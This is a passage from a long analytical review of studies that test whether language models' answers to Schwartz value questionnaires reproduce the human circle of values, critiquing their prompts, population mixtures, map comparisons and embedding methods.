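Elyoseph also pooled the 40 runs of the four models and correlated the ten values across the runs. Some correlations fit Schwartz's theory well, such as 0.75 between achievement and hedonism and 0.62 between conformity and tradition. Elyoseph considers the pattern similar to Schwartz's model and counts it as evidence that the questionnaire is valid for language models.

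The full set of correlations is less convincing. Correlations average 0.11 across the ten pairs of neighbouring values and −0.31 across the five pairs of opposites, which weakly fits the circle. But the two openness values, self-direction and stimulation, correlate at −0.47, and security and tradition, both conservation values, correlate at −0.41. Achievement and benevolence are opposites but correlate at 0.26. Elyoseph could also tell the four models' profiles apart statistically, so much of the pattern may reflect differences between them.

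*Beyond Value Benchmarks* looks for structure within each model. In its Q-sort, 35 people and 12 models ranked 140 moral statements, such as "Breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious moral failure." The people dragged the statements into nine columns, with room for 8 statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. The models listed all 140 in order of priority, and a program divided each list into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7.

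The researchers built the human map from differences between people. They looked for people who had sorted the statements in similar ways and found three shared viewpoints, represented by 22, 8 and 5 people. Each viewpoint is an idealised ranking of the 140 statements. A statement's positions in the three rankings are its coordinates on the map.

For a model, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how a set of numbers varies together, to the differences between its ten runs. This gave three patterns of change from run to run. A statement's coordinates are measures of how strongly it contributes to each pattern.

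The study compared the maps in two ways. GPT-5.1 had the highest Procrustes correlation, at 0.372. The second measure is the rank correlation between the distances on the two maps, across all 9,730 pairs of statements. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on this measure, at 0.176. Both results were at temperature 0. The study gives no chance level, but unrelated maps with this many points would have a Procrustes correlation of about 0.1 and an average distance correlation of zero. The best models therefore scored above chance, but their maps were far from a close match. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than unrelated maps.

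Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have no score at either temperature because they gave the same ranking in every run. The researchers rightly report these cases as undefined rather than as a poor match.

### Is a model's variation comparable with differences between people?

A statement's coordinate on the human map measures how highly a group of people ranks it, while its coordinate on a model's map measures how much its rank varies between runs. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the runs, so the model's usual priorities do not affect its map. If a model reproduced the most common human viewpoint in every run, apart from a few random swaps, its map would show only the swaps and would score near chance, even though a large group of people shared its priorities.

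The results show signs of this problem. The study also measures how closely a model's runs agree with one another, and the models with the steadiest priorities tend to look least human. This agreement correlates at −0.82 with the Procrustes score, which is higher when a model's map is closer to the human one. The correlation is the same across the nine models with a score at temperature 0 and the ten with a score at 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs correlate at 0.997, but its Procrustes score is only 0.065. GPT-5.1 has the best score, although its runs correlate at only 0.47. The researchers conclude that stability and similarity to people are separate properties. It seems at least as likely that when a model's answers barely vary, its map mostly reflects noise.

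The comparison has some justification, because a model's earlier choices in a ranking affect its later ones. If a run happens to put one statement about personal freedom near the top, it might also rank other statements about freedom higher. Variation between runs would then follow the same pattern as disagreements between people. The low scores suggest that this happens only weakly. But they do not show how a model would answer for two people with different values, because the prompt contained no instruction to represent different people.

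A closer human equivalent would be one person sorting the statements ten times. The researchers could instead have treated the 12 models as 12 respondents and looked for shared viewpoints among them, as they did with the people. They did compare each model's average ranking with the most similar of the three human viewpoints. This is a fairer test because it uses the model's actual priorities. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities also resembled the human ones only slightly.

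The human standard also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and 31 of the 35 were under 35 years old. The three viewpoints hardly changed when any one person was left out, but their content is odd. The lowest column of the most common viewpoint, which the researchers call "Empathic Protection", is labeled "extremely unacceptable" and includes the statement that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. Few people would reject that statement outright. Most people would accept nearly all of the 140 statements, but the sorting rules require participants to put eight of them at the bottom.

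The statements also cover Schwartz's circle unevenly. 42 of the 140 concern justice and equality for all people, while none measures stimulation, humility or power over resources. Even a perfect match would show only that a model organises these moral statements as the participants did, not that its values form the circle.

GPT-5.1's ranking of the 140 statements also depended largely on the wording of the prompt. Its average rankings under different wordings correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Each average came from only three runs, so some disagreement is expected. But given how well single runs agree under one wording, two such averages should correlate at about 0.74 if the wording made no difference.

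### Five factors from the models' own language

All of these studies score models on values that psychologists identified in people, so they could miss it if models organise their values differently. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* therefore starts from text that models wrote. It follows an old idea in psychology that a language develops words for whatever matters to its speakers.

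The researchers gathered model answers from earlier studies and used language models to extract statements that express values and to name those values. After removing near-duplicates, they had 123 names, from "equity" and "adventure" to "punctuality". They wrote a question for each one, in the style of a user who wants advice, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. Another language model then rated how far the answers supported each value. Finally, the researchers grouped values whose ratings rose and fell together, and arrived at five factors. They also scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values, which gives the following correlations:

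| Schwartz's value | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
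| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Risk-taking looks very much like one of the two main axes of Schwartz's circle, since it correlates positively with the openness values and strongly negatively with all three conservation values. Social responsibility corresponds roughly to self-transcendence. Self-enhancement splits, because self-competence correlates with achievement but hardly at all with power. Rationality, which covers objectivity, logic, neutrality and reliance on evidence, has no close equivalent among the ten values. The researchers see this as a difference between models and people. It could also reflect a difference between the two lists, because Schwartz aimed to describe people's goals in life, and neutrality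 is more a standard for giving advice.

This structure came from models that had mostly been prompted to hold particular values, though. The study's 693 "respondents" were 33 models, each under 21 different prompts. One prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. The other 20 told it to answer as an assistant that desires something specific, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules and laws. Nineteen of these covered Schwartz's nineteen values, in wording taken from Rozen and colleagues, and the last concerned animal welfare. Telling models to seek excitement in some runs and safety in others could by itself produce a risk-taking factor. So although the names of the values came from the models' own language, much of the variation used to group them came from Schwartz's list.

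The rating model may have added to the pattern. It judged all 123 values from the same answers, so if it treats "equity" and "equality" as nearly the same, their scores will rise and fall together across respondents. Both values are part of social responsibility, which has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96.

The researchers also tested whether their five factors describe the ratings better than Schwartz's values do. On one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order values 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. None of the three fits well by the standard of Elyoseph, who required at least 0.90 on the same index. On another index, the five factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's theory. The test gave the five factors an advantage, because the researchers had derived them from half of the same data and dropped values that did not fit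 clearly. To test Schwartz's theory, they sorted the 123 names into his categories by similarity of meaning instead of using his questionnaire.

One part of the study did use only the plain assistant prompt. The researchers measured 17 models on the five factors twice, once with questions about values and once with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. A model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, with one exception at 0.19. This suggests that default profiles can persist across quite different conversations. But each correlation is based on only five pairs of scores, and most chat models probably rate high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking. Profiles from two different models might therefore correlate almost as strongly as two profiles from the same model, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

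## What changes when a model is told to hold a particular value?

Under the basic prompt, little causes a model's answers to differ between runs. A value prompt adds a source of variation by telling the model to answer as a person who holds a stated value, which the researcher changes across runs. Two studies have used such prompts to look for the circle. Rozen and colleagues compared a value prompt with four other prompts on six models. Yehudai and colleagues ran ten value prompts on seven other models and combined the runs into simulated populations.

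### Five prompts for one questionnaire

Rozen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (version 0314), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and four models whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and 27 billion. Each model received all 57 PVQ-RR items in one session. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each prompt at each of the two temperatures, or 3,000 times in all.

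The basic prompt asks how much each person described "is like you" on the six-point scale and tells the model not to explain its answers. The other four prompts add one sentence to it:

- **The value prompt**, which the researchers call Value Anchoring, says "Answer as a person that is" and adds a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" or "being free to act independently".
- **The demographic prompt** gives a random age between 18 and 75, a gender, a type of occupation and a hobby.
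- **The generated persona prompt** uses a description of two or three sentences that the model itself wrote beforehand. One by Gemini introduces Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her career, her friends and her family.
- **The name prompt** gives only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Lopez or Mr. Hoffman. The 300 names come in equal numbers from five ethnic groups.

The twenty value phrases, one for each of the nineteen values and one for animal welfare, come from a different questionnaire, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. Rozen and colleagues point out that the phrases do not refer directly to the PVQ-RR items, but some are worded similarly. The phrase for interpersonal conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and one of the items describes a man who thinks it is important never to annoy anyone. A high score on the named value therefore shows little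 more than that the model followed the instruction. Scores on the other eighteen values are more informative, because the prompt does not specify them.

### The ranking of values

Rozen and colleagues averaged the centred scores for each value over all runs under a prompt. They compared the resulting ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. With value prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 across models and temperatures.

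The clearest failure to match human rankings was GPT-4 under the basic prompt. It ranked conformity to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and benevolence-caring 18th, where people rank it first. Rozen and colleagues suspect such answers reflect quirks of the training data.

The researchers named every value in the prompts. If they named each one equally often, the ranking, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, came from the model rather than the prompts. Parts of this ranking were also more extreme in the models than in people. People rate power-dominance 1.40 points below their own average rating, while at temperature 0 all six models rated it between 1.72 and 2.30 points below average. Concern for nature, which people rank 12th, scored higher in every model than in people. Part of that difference could come from the list of phrases used in the prompts, since four of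 the twenty concern universalism or animals, and naming one value also raises the scores of neighbouring values.

Models could rank values much as people do without being told to hold a particular value. The correlation with the human order exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, and Rozen and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent across prompts. But when Gemini answered under people's names at temperature 0.7, it ranked humility second and benevolence-caring 13th, and the correlation calculated from the printed ranks was only about 0.49.

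GPT-4's answers under the name prompt show that a model can rank values much as people do while revealing little about how those values are related. At temperature 0, six values had exactly the same average, 0.66 points above the model's overall rating. These were the two benevolence values, the two self-direction values and two of the universalism values, the same six that people rank highest. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave the top rating to nearly all of these items, whatever the name. If so, its ranking agrees well with the human one, but its answers contain almost no information about how these six values vary together.

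### The circle

To compare value structures, Rozen and colleagues fitted each model's map of the nineteen values to the human map and measured the remaining disparity. The disparity is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.9 for unrelated maps. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for temperature 0 and the second for 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Value | Demographic | Generated persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
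| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
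| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

The disparity averaged 0.15 with value prompts (range 0.10 to 0.23) and 0.70 with the basic prompt (range 0.42 to 0.92). The averages for the other three prompts were between 0.36 and 0.40.

The basic prompt also gave erratic results. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, the disparity fell from 0.61 to 0.44 for the larger Llama model but rose from 0.42 to 0.82 for the smaller Gemma model. Such swings are unsurprising when the mapped runs are nearly identical. With the value prompt, no model's disparity changed by more than 0.02 between the two temperatures.

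The value prompt was the best, or within 0.02 of the best, for every model, while the other prompts worked well on some models and badly on others. This is slightly weaker than Rozen and colleagues' claim that the value prompt consistently gives a significantly closer match than the others. GPT-4 did equally well at temperature 0.7 with personas it had written itself. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 with names and 0.11 with value prompts (lower is better), and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with the demographic prompt (0.15) than with the value prompt (0.17). The scores have no margins of error, so differences this small mean little.

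Gemma's answers also varied in roughly the pattern that people's do when the prompt gave only a title and a surname, so a human-like map does not require an instruction about values. This may happen because models associate groups of people with typical values. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found such associations in GPT-4o, which greatly exaggerated the differences between men and women in conformity and tradition, and those between the political left and right. If a model treats some surnames as a sign of a traditional outlook, and gives traditional people low scores on stimulation, the names alone could produce part of a circle. Checking this would require the average scores for each group of names, which Rozen and colleagues did not report.

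### Does the whole questionnaire have to be in one session?

Items in the same session could influence one another, so Rozen and colleagues repeated the test on the two Llama models with one question at a time. The value prompt again scored best, at 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. In the larger model, generated personas improved to 0.20, much closer to the value prompt than before. These extra results need some caution because they appear to contain a copying error. In each model, three of the four prompts have identical printed scores at both temperatures, while the scores for names differ widely (0.61 and 0.37 in one model, 0.48 and 0.69 in the other).

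In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince (2026) found a much larger effect of separating the items. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini 300 times in each of several formats, with a generic persona and no stated value. When they presented all 57 items at once, 16 of the 19 values reached a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60. When they sent each item in a separate request, with no memory of the others, none did, and most alphas were close to zero.

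Hyland and colleagues conclude that a model needs some surrounding context to reason coherently about values. But the way they calculated alpha would produce the same result for a coherent model. Alpha is high only if answers to the items for one value vary together from run to run. If every item is sent as a separate request with the same prompt, the answers grouped as "run 17" are no more related to each other than to those in run 18. The differences between runs are then due to chance, and alpha is near zero even if the model's priorities are perfectly steady.

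With a value prompt, all the answers in a run share the named value, and that value differs between runs. Scores on items that measure the same value should therefore rise and fall together across runs, even when each item is sent in a separate request. Llama's results when items were asked one at a time fit this expectation, although the model may still have seen its earlier answers in that test.

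### Scores fall with distance from the named value

Rozen and colleagues next looked at how a value prompt changes a single value profile. They arranged the nineteen values in their order around the circle and rotated each profile so that the value named in the prompt was at position 0. This put its two neighbours at positions 1 and 18 and the values opposite it at positions 9 and 10. They then averaged the rotated profiles over the nineteen named values.

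This averaging also cancels out a model's general preference for benevolence over power, because each value takes each position once. That leaves the effect of naming a value.

In five of the six models, the averaged scores closely followed a sine wave around the circle of values. They were highest for the named value, nearly as high for its neighbours, and lowest on the opposite side of the circle. For instance, a prompt that names stimulation would also tend to raise self-direction and hedonism and lower conformity and security. Neighbouring values therefore rise and fall together when different runs name different values, and a map displays this pattern as a circle.

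Gemma 2 9B's scores did not follow the wave as the other models' did, yet its map was among the closest to the human one, with disparities of 0.10 and 0.11. A good map evidently does not require a smooth wave. The average could also hide failures in the other models. If naming humility left the other values unchanged, but naming power or universalism produced a strong wave, the average over nineteen prompts would still look like a wave. Separate curves for each named value would show whether this happened, but Rozen and colleagues show only the average.

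### Mixing the runs into a population

Yehudai and colleagues used longer prompts. The first begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then defines power as status, prestige and control over people and resources. They used one such prompt for each of the ten values in Schwartz's 1992 theory, with definitions that Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv published in 1995. The definitions seem to matter, because in a separate test with yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, prompts that only named a value produced the expected correlations among the higher-order values less consistently.

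All seven models answered the PVQ-40 under each prompt. Yehudai and colleagues used human data to decide how many runs of each kind to include, because the mixture affects the correlations. According to Erich Witte, Adrian Stanciu and Klaus Boehnke, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Such a high figure is unsurprising under Schwartz's theory, in which neighbouring values serve similar goals. Someone who cares a great deal about benevolence will often care almost as much about universalism, so neither stands out. The figure must also depend on how far one value has to lead the others to count as dominant.

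Yehudai and colleagues tried five mixtures, three of which handle these people differently. The third column of the table shows how each mixture would treat a value that is dominant in 10% of people. The last column shows the average fit across the seven models, where 100 is a perfect match and unrelated maps score about 20.

| Mixture | How it works | Share of runs for such a value | Average fit |
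|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every value prompt gets a tenth of the runs | 10% | 79.4 |
| H-Norm | Leaves out people with no dominant value and scales up the rest | 21% | 80.9 |
| H-Even | Divides people with no dominant value equally among the ten values | 15% | 81.8 |
| H-NP | Represents people with no dominant value by runs without a value prompt | 10% | 82.8 |
| Model-specific | Gives more runs to value prompts that produce human-like correlations on their own | Varies | 78.8 |

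In the third column, H-Norm divides 10% by the 47% of people who have a dominant value, and H-Even adds a tenth of the remaining 53% to the original 10%. H-NP keeps the value at 10% and leaves more than half of all runs without a value prompt.

Every mixture gave a map much closer to the human one than chance would. The 35 scores ranged from 71.1, for the smaller of two OpenAI models, to 88.4, corresponding to disparities of 0.29 and 0.12. Rozen and colleagues' value prompts gave disparities of 0.10 to 0.23, so the two studies agree well despite their different questionnaires, models and wording. Yehudai and colleagues describe the human samples behind their behavioural tests but do not say which sample supplied the correlations between values.

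The model-specific mixture did worse on average than equal shares. The researchers set its weights by correlating the values across runs under one value prompt at a time and checking how human-like the correlations were. Runs under a single prompt differ only by chance, so these weights probably reflect mostly noise.

### Why would runs without a value prompt improve the fit?

The H-NP mixture fitted better than equal shares in all seven models and was the best of the five mixtures in six. Yehudai and colleagues infer that a model without a value prompt is the most effective stand-in for people with no dominant value.

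The structure of the mixture suggests a different explanation. H-NP and H-Norm use the ten value prompts in the same proportions, so any difference between them must come from the runs without a value prompt. Let q be the share of those runs, B the table of covariances among them, and A the table for the value-prompted runs. (A covariance is a correlation before division by the spread of the two values.) Let d be the list of differences between the two groups' average scores. For the whole population, the covariance table is

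C = (1 − q)A + qB + q(1 − q)ddᵀ

Repeated runs of one prompt vary little, so B is small. If the two groups had the same average profile, d would be zero and C would be almost exactly 0.47 times A. Multiplying every covariance by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged, so the extra runs would have almost no effect on the map.

The improvement must therefore come mainly from d. Suppose that, compared with the average value-prompted run, runs without a value prompt score one point higher on benevolence and universalism and one point lower on power. With q at 0.53, this adds 0.25 to the covariance between benevolence and universalism and subtracts 0.25 from the covariance of each with power. This moves neighbouring values closer together on the map and opposing values further apart. These numbers are invented, but unprompted models do tend to favour universalism and reject power.

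The better fit thus shows that the default profile differs from the average value-prompted profile in a way that brings the simulated population closer to the human one. It does not show whether the default profile resembles people without a dominant value, which would take a direct comparison with those people's average profile. Half of the simulated population also consists of near-copies of one respondent, while the people they represent presumably differ a good deal from one another.

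### Does a larger model fit better?

Yehudai and colleagues report that neither a model's size nor its general performance reliably predicts its fit. The table lists the seven models by size, with the average over all five mixtures in the last column.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Uniform | H-NP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 8 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Google | 11 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
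| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | about 20 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | about 47 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 70 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | about 120 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 235 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 82.2 |

Across developers, size clearly does not help. GPT-OSS-120B did no better than Flan-T5-XXL, an older model a tenth of its size, and Mixtral had the highest average. Within a family, the larger model did better in three of the four pairs. The larger Llama 3 and GPT-OSS models each beat their smaller counterparts under every mixture. Among Rozen and colleagues' models, the larger Llama 3.1 fitted better than the smaller, but the smaller Gemma 2 fitted better than the larger. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that differences in training between developers could hide a modest effect of size.

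The choice of model matters most in the scores that Yehudai and colleagues report. The averages for the seven models span 12 points, while those for the five mixtures span only 4. They also write that the choice of mixture matters more than a model's size or benchmark results. Those two features don't explain the differences between models, and neither study has identified what does.

### Many runs, few kinds of respondent

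A simulated population can contain hundreds of runs and still have little variety. Rozen and colleagues' 300 value-prompted runs use only twenty phrases. If they divided the runs evenly, each phrase got 15, and at temperature 0 those 15 would be nearly identical. The correlations would then be based on about twenty different respondents. Yehudai and colleagues' populations are based on ten, or eleven with H-NP. Extra runs make the average answer to each prompt more precise, but they do not add variety. For precision, 300 runs are plenty, since the averages in Hyland and colleagues' data settled after 150 to 200.

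Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much variety is missing when a model plays many people. They described 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, including each person's values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions, on topics such as trust and immigration, that the real person had also answered.

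The information in the descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers, and the rest reflected everything else about them, along with chance. In the models' answers, the same information produced variation equal to 62% (Gemini) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the total human variation. The models therefore greatly overstated the differences between people with different descriptions and greatly understated those between people with the same description. Giving the models the same description repeatedly reproduced only 12% of the variation that descriptions leave unexplained in people.

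Stated values also influenced the models' answers more than the human data warranted. Values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. In the models, a statement about someone's values seems to strongly influence the other answers given for that person. This fits the results with value prompts, where a single phrase shifts the whole profile.

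Suchecki and Florès also counted effective dimensions, a number that would be 15 if all the answers varied independently and 1 if they all rose and fell together. People's answers had nearly ten and the models' about five. If models' answers to value questionnaires also have fewer dimensions than people's, a good match on a two-dimensional map could be misleading, because the map leaves out much of the variation in people's answers but may capture most of the variation in a model's. Suchecki and Florès studied attitudes and used much fuller descriptions, so researchers would need to count the dimensions in the value data directly.

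*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) adds variety by giving every simulated respondent a different combination of personality traits. It samples these traits to match the correlations found in people, then conditions a language model on them. The answers reproduced the five human personality factors fairly well, with an average similarity of about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even for questions the model was not trained on. This method has clear advantages for simulating a population, but it is a weaker test of what the model adds than a value prompt, because the researchers supply the correlations between traits. A value prompt names one value and leaves the model to supply its relations to the others.

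### Evidence from newer models

The models in both central studies are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The most recent are Qwen3-235B and the two GPT-OSS models, all from 2025. No one appears to have repeated the full circle test on 2026's frontier models, but there is a test of part of the effect.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team, which is not the one that surveyed 106 models, wrote 36 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed a value.

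The researchers compared three versions of each scenario. In the first, the model spoke for a person who favored a given value, such as a security official. In the second, it spoke for the opposing side, and in the third, it had no role. The value's score should be highest in the first version and lowest in the second. This order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, with four ties and three reversals. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points, and it ranged from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

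Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, also received an instruction much like a value prompt. It told them to act as someone whose whole outlook was "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by one value and its definition. The named value then ranked first in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two of them without the instruction, but other values rose a long way, such as power, which had been ninth in GPT-5.2 and last in Qwen3-Max.

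These results confirm that recent models still respond strongly to a stated value, in free text as well as in ratings. They do not show how the instruction affects the values it leaves out, which is the essential part of the circle test. A model that put the named value first and left the other nine in their usual order would also score 20 out of 20.

Other evidence suggests that prompting does not work equally well for every value. Han and colleagues had models rate how similar ready-made answers to real users' questions were to the models' own thoughts. To link the answers to values, they used ratings of the same answers by people who had also completed a 21-item PVQ. Prompting controlled some values effectively, including universalism and hedonism, but had unexpected effects on others, such as benevolence.

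An earlier step in the same study suggests a possible reason. Han and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write answers that each expressed a particular value, but only 11.25% matched the intended value, so they had the model write varied answers instead. A text can sound benevolent without especially appealing to people who score high on benevolence. This difference hardly shows on the PVQ, because its items describe values openly and a model can recognise which ones fit the prompt.

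Zhang, Xiao and colleagues may already have the data for a stricter test. They had to score all ten values under each instruction to rank the named value against the other nine. Correlating those scores across the ten instructions would show whether the circle also appears in the free-text answers of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The team plans to publish its dataset.

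## Why does naming one value arrange all the others?

Rozen and colleagues argue that value prompts produce a human-like map because scores fall in a wave with distance from the named value. Trigonometry supports this, since scores that follow such a wave must produce the circle on the map. It is harder to explain how the model's scores come to reflect which values are near the named one.

### From a wave to a circle

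Give every value an angle on the circle. Let θ be the angle of the value being scored and φ the angle of the value named in the prompt, and suppose that the score is

s = a + b cos(θ − φ)

Here a is the middle of the wave and b is its height. Suppose also that the prompts name values spaced evenly around the circle. Every value then averages a over all the prompts, and the covariance of two values at θ₁ and θ₂ is the average of

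b² cos(θ₁ − φ) cos(θ₂ − φ) = (b²/2) [cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2φ)]

The last term changes with the prompt and averages zero over three or more evenly spaced prompts. This leaves a covariance of (b²/2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Setting θ₁ equal to θ₂ gives each value's variance, b²/2, and dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

With the usual conversion d = √(2(1 − r)), the distance between two values is twice the sine of half the angle between them, which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. MDS therefore places the values on a perfect circle and reproduces every distance exactly.

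Four values and four prompts are enough to see this happen. The named value scores 5, its neighbours 3.5 and its opposite 2.

| Value named in the prompt | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Conservation | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Self-transcendence | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Every column averages 3.5. Openness scores differ from that average by 1.5, 0, −1.5 and 0, and conservation scores by −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 0, so the two correlate at −1. Self-enhancement scores differ from the average only in the rows where openness scores do not, so those two correlate at 0. These correlations place the values at the corners of a square on the map.

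The result does not depend on the height of the wave. Scores of 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 and 3.5 would give the same square, as long as random variation did not obscure the differences between them.

The wave doesn't have to be smooth either. If a model answers ten prompts, each naming one of ten values, and rates the named value 5 and everything else 2, it follows its instruction perfectly. But every pair of values then correlates at −0.11, so the correlations don't arrange the values in a circle. If the model also gives a 5 to the named value's two neighbours, the correlations become 0.52 for neighbours, 0.05 for values two steps apart and −0.43 for all pairs further apart. Classical MDS, which computes the map directly instead of adjusting it step by step, then places the ten values evenly around a circle in the right order.

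This second model contains no information about which values conflict. It treats the value opposite the named one just like a value three steps away. So a model only needs information about which values are close to each other to produce Schwartz's circle, and it could get this in at least three ways. It could compare the meaning of the prompt with the meaning of each item. It could have memorized Schwartz's theory or his questionnaire from its training text. Or it could have learned from that text how people who hold a given value tend to answer.

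### How far does the meaning of the items go?

A prompt about obeying all rules and laws is close in meaning to an item about following rules when nobody is watching. It is fairly close to an item about keeping customs and far from one about seeking excitement. If a model rated items only by how close they are in meaning to the prompt, neighbouring values would score high together.

Researchers can measure how close texts are in meaning by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Max Pellert, Clemens Lechner and colleagues computed embeddings for the 57 items of the PVQ-RR. They treated each position in the list as a respondent, and the number in that position as the respondent's rating of the item. They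 could then run the usual analysis on ratings that came only from the items' text, without any person or model answering the questionnaire.

The raw embeddings produced hardly any negative correlations, because all the items are similar in wording and style. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding. If the positions in an embedding are treated as respondents, this is the same as centring each respondent's answers, so some negative correlations must appear whatever the items mean. Pellert and colleagues still count these correlations as a success of the method.

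The pattern of positive and negative correlations between values is better evidence, and it resembles the human pattern. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the embeddings correlate at 0.74 with those from people, so the text alone accounts for 55% of the variation in the human correlations. The values also formed a rough circle on the map. After a Procrustes fit to Schwartz and Cieciuch's pooled human map, the congruence coefficients for the two dimensions were 0.88 and 0.82.

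If the values spread about equally along both dimensions, these coefficients correspond to a disparity of roughly 0.28. An analysis of the items' text, without any respondent, therefore comes close to Rozen and colleagues' weakest result with a value prompt, which was 0.23 on the same questionnaire and the same human data.

But not every embedding model extracts this structure from the text. The 0.28 is the best result of five models. The same conversion gives about 0.44 for the runner-up, from Google, and about 0.84 for the worst, which other researchers had trained specifically on personality items.

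Text also predicts human correlations on other questionnaires. In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a model, SurveyBot3000, to estimate from the wording of two items how strongly people's answers to them correlate. Vuorre (2025), in *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, reports that they then tested it on new items with 450 new participants. The estimates correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between scales. The correlation is higher for scales because averaging over several items cancels some of the error in each, and a value score is also an average over several items.

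SurveyBot3000 had learned from human answers how wording translates into correlations, so its accuracy is not a pure measure of meaning. One reviewer, Zak Hussain, also wrote that even small language models encode more than what words mean, including which items occur together in online studies and how socially desirable a statement sounds. In response, Hommel and Arslan searched their base model's training text and concluded that leaked data did not explain their results. The broader point also applies to Pellert and colleagues' embeddings, because a model that learns what sentences mean from text people wrote also learns something about people.

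### Overlap between the prompts and the items

Item meaning can explain the results with value prompts only if the prompts overlap in meaning with the items. Schwartz wrote the PVQ-40 portraits to express the same definitions that Yehudai and colleagues put in their prompts.

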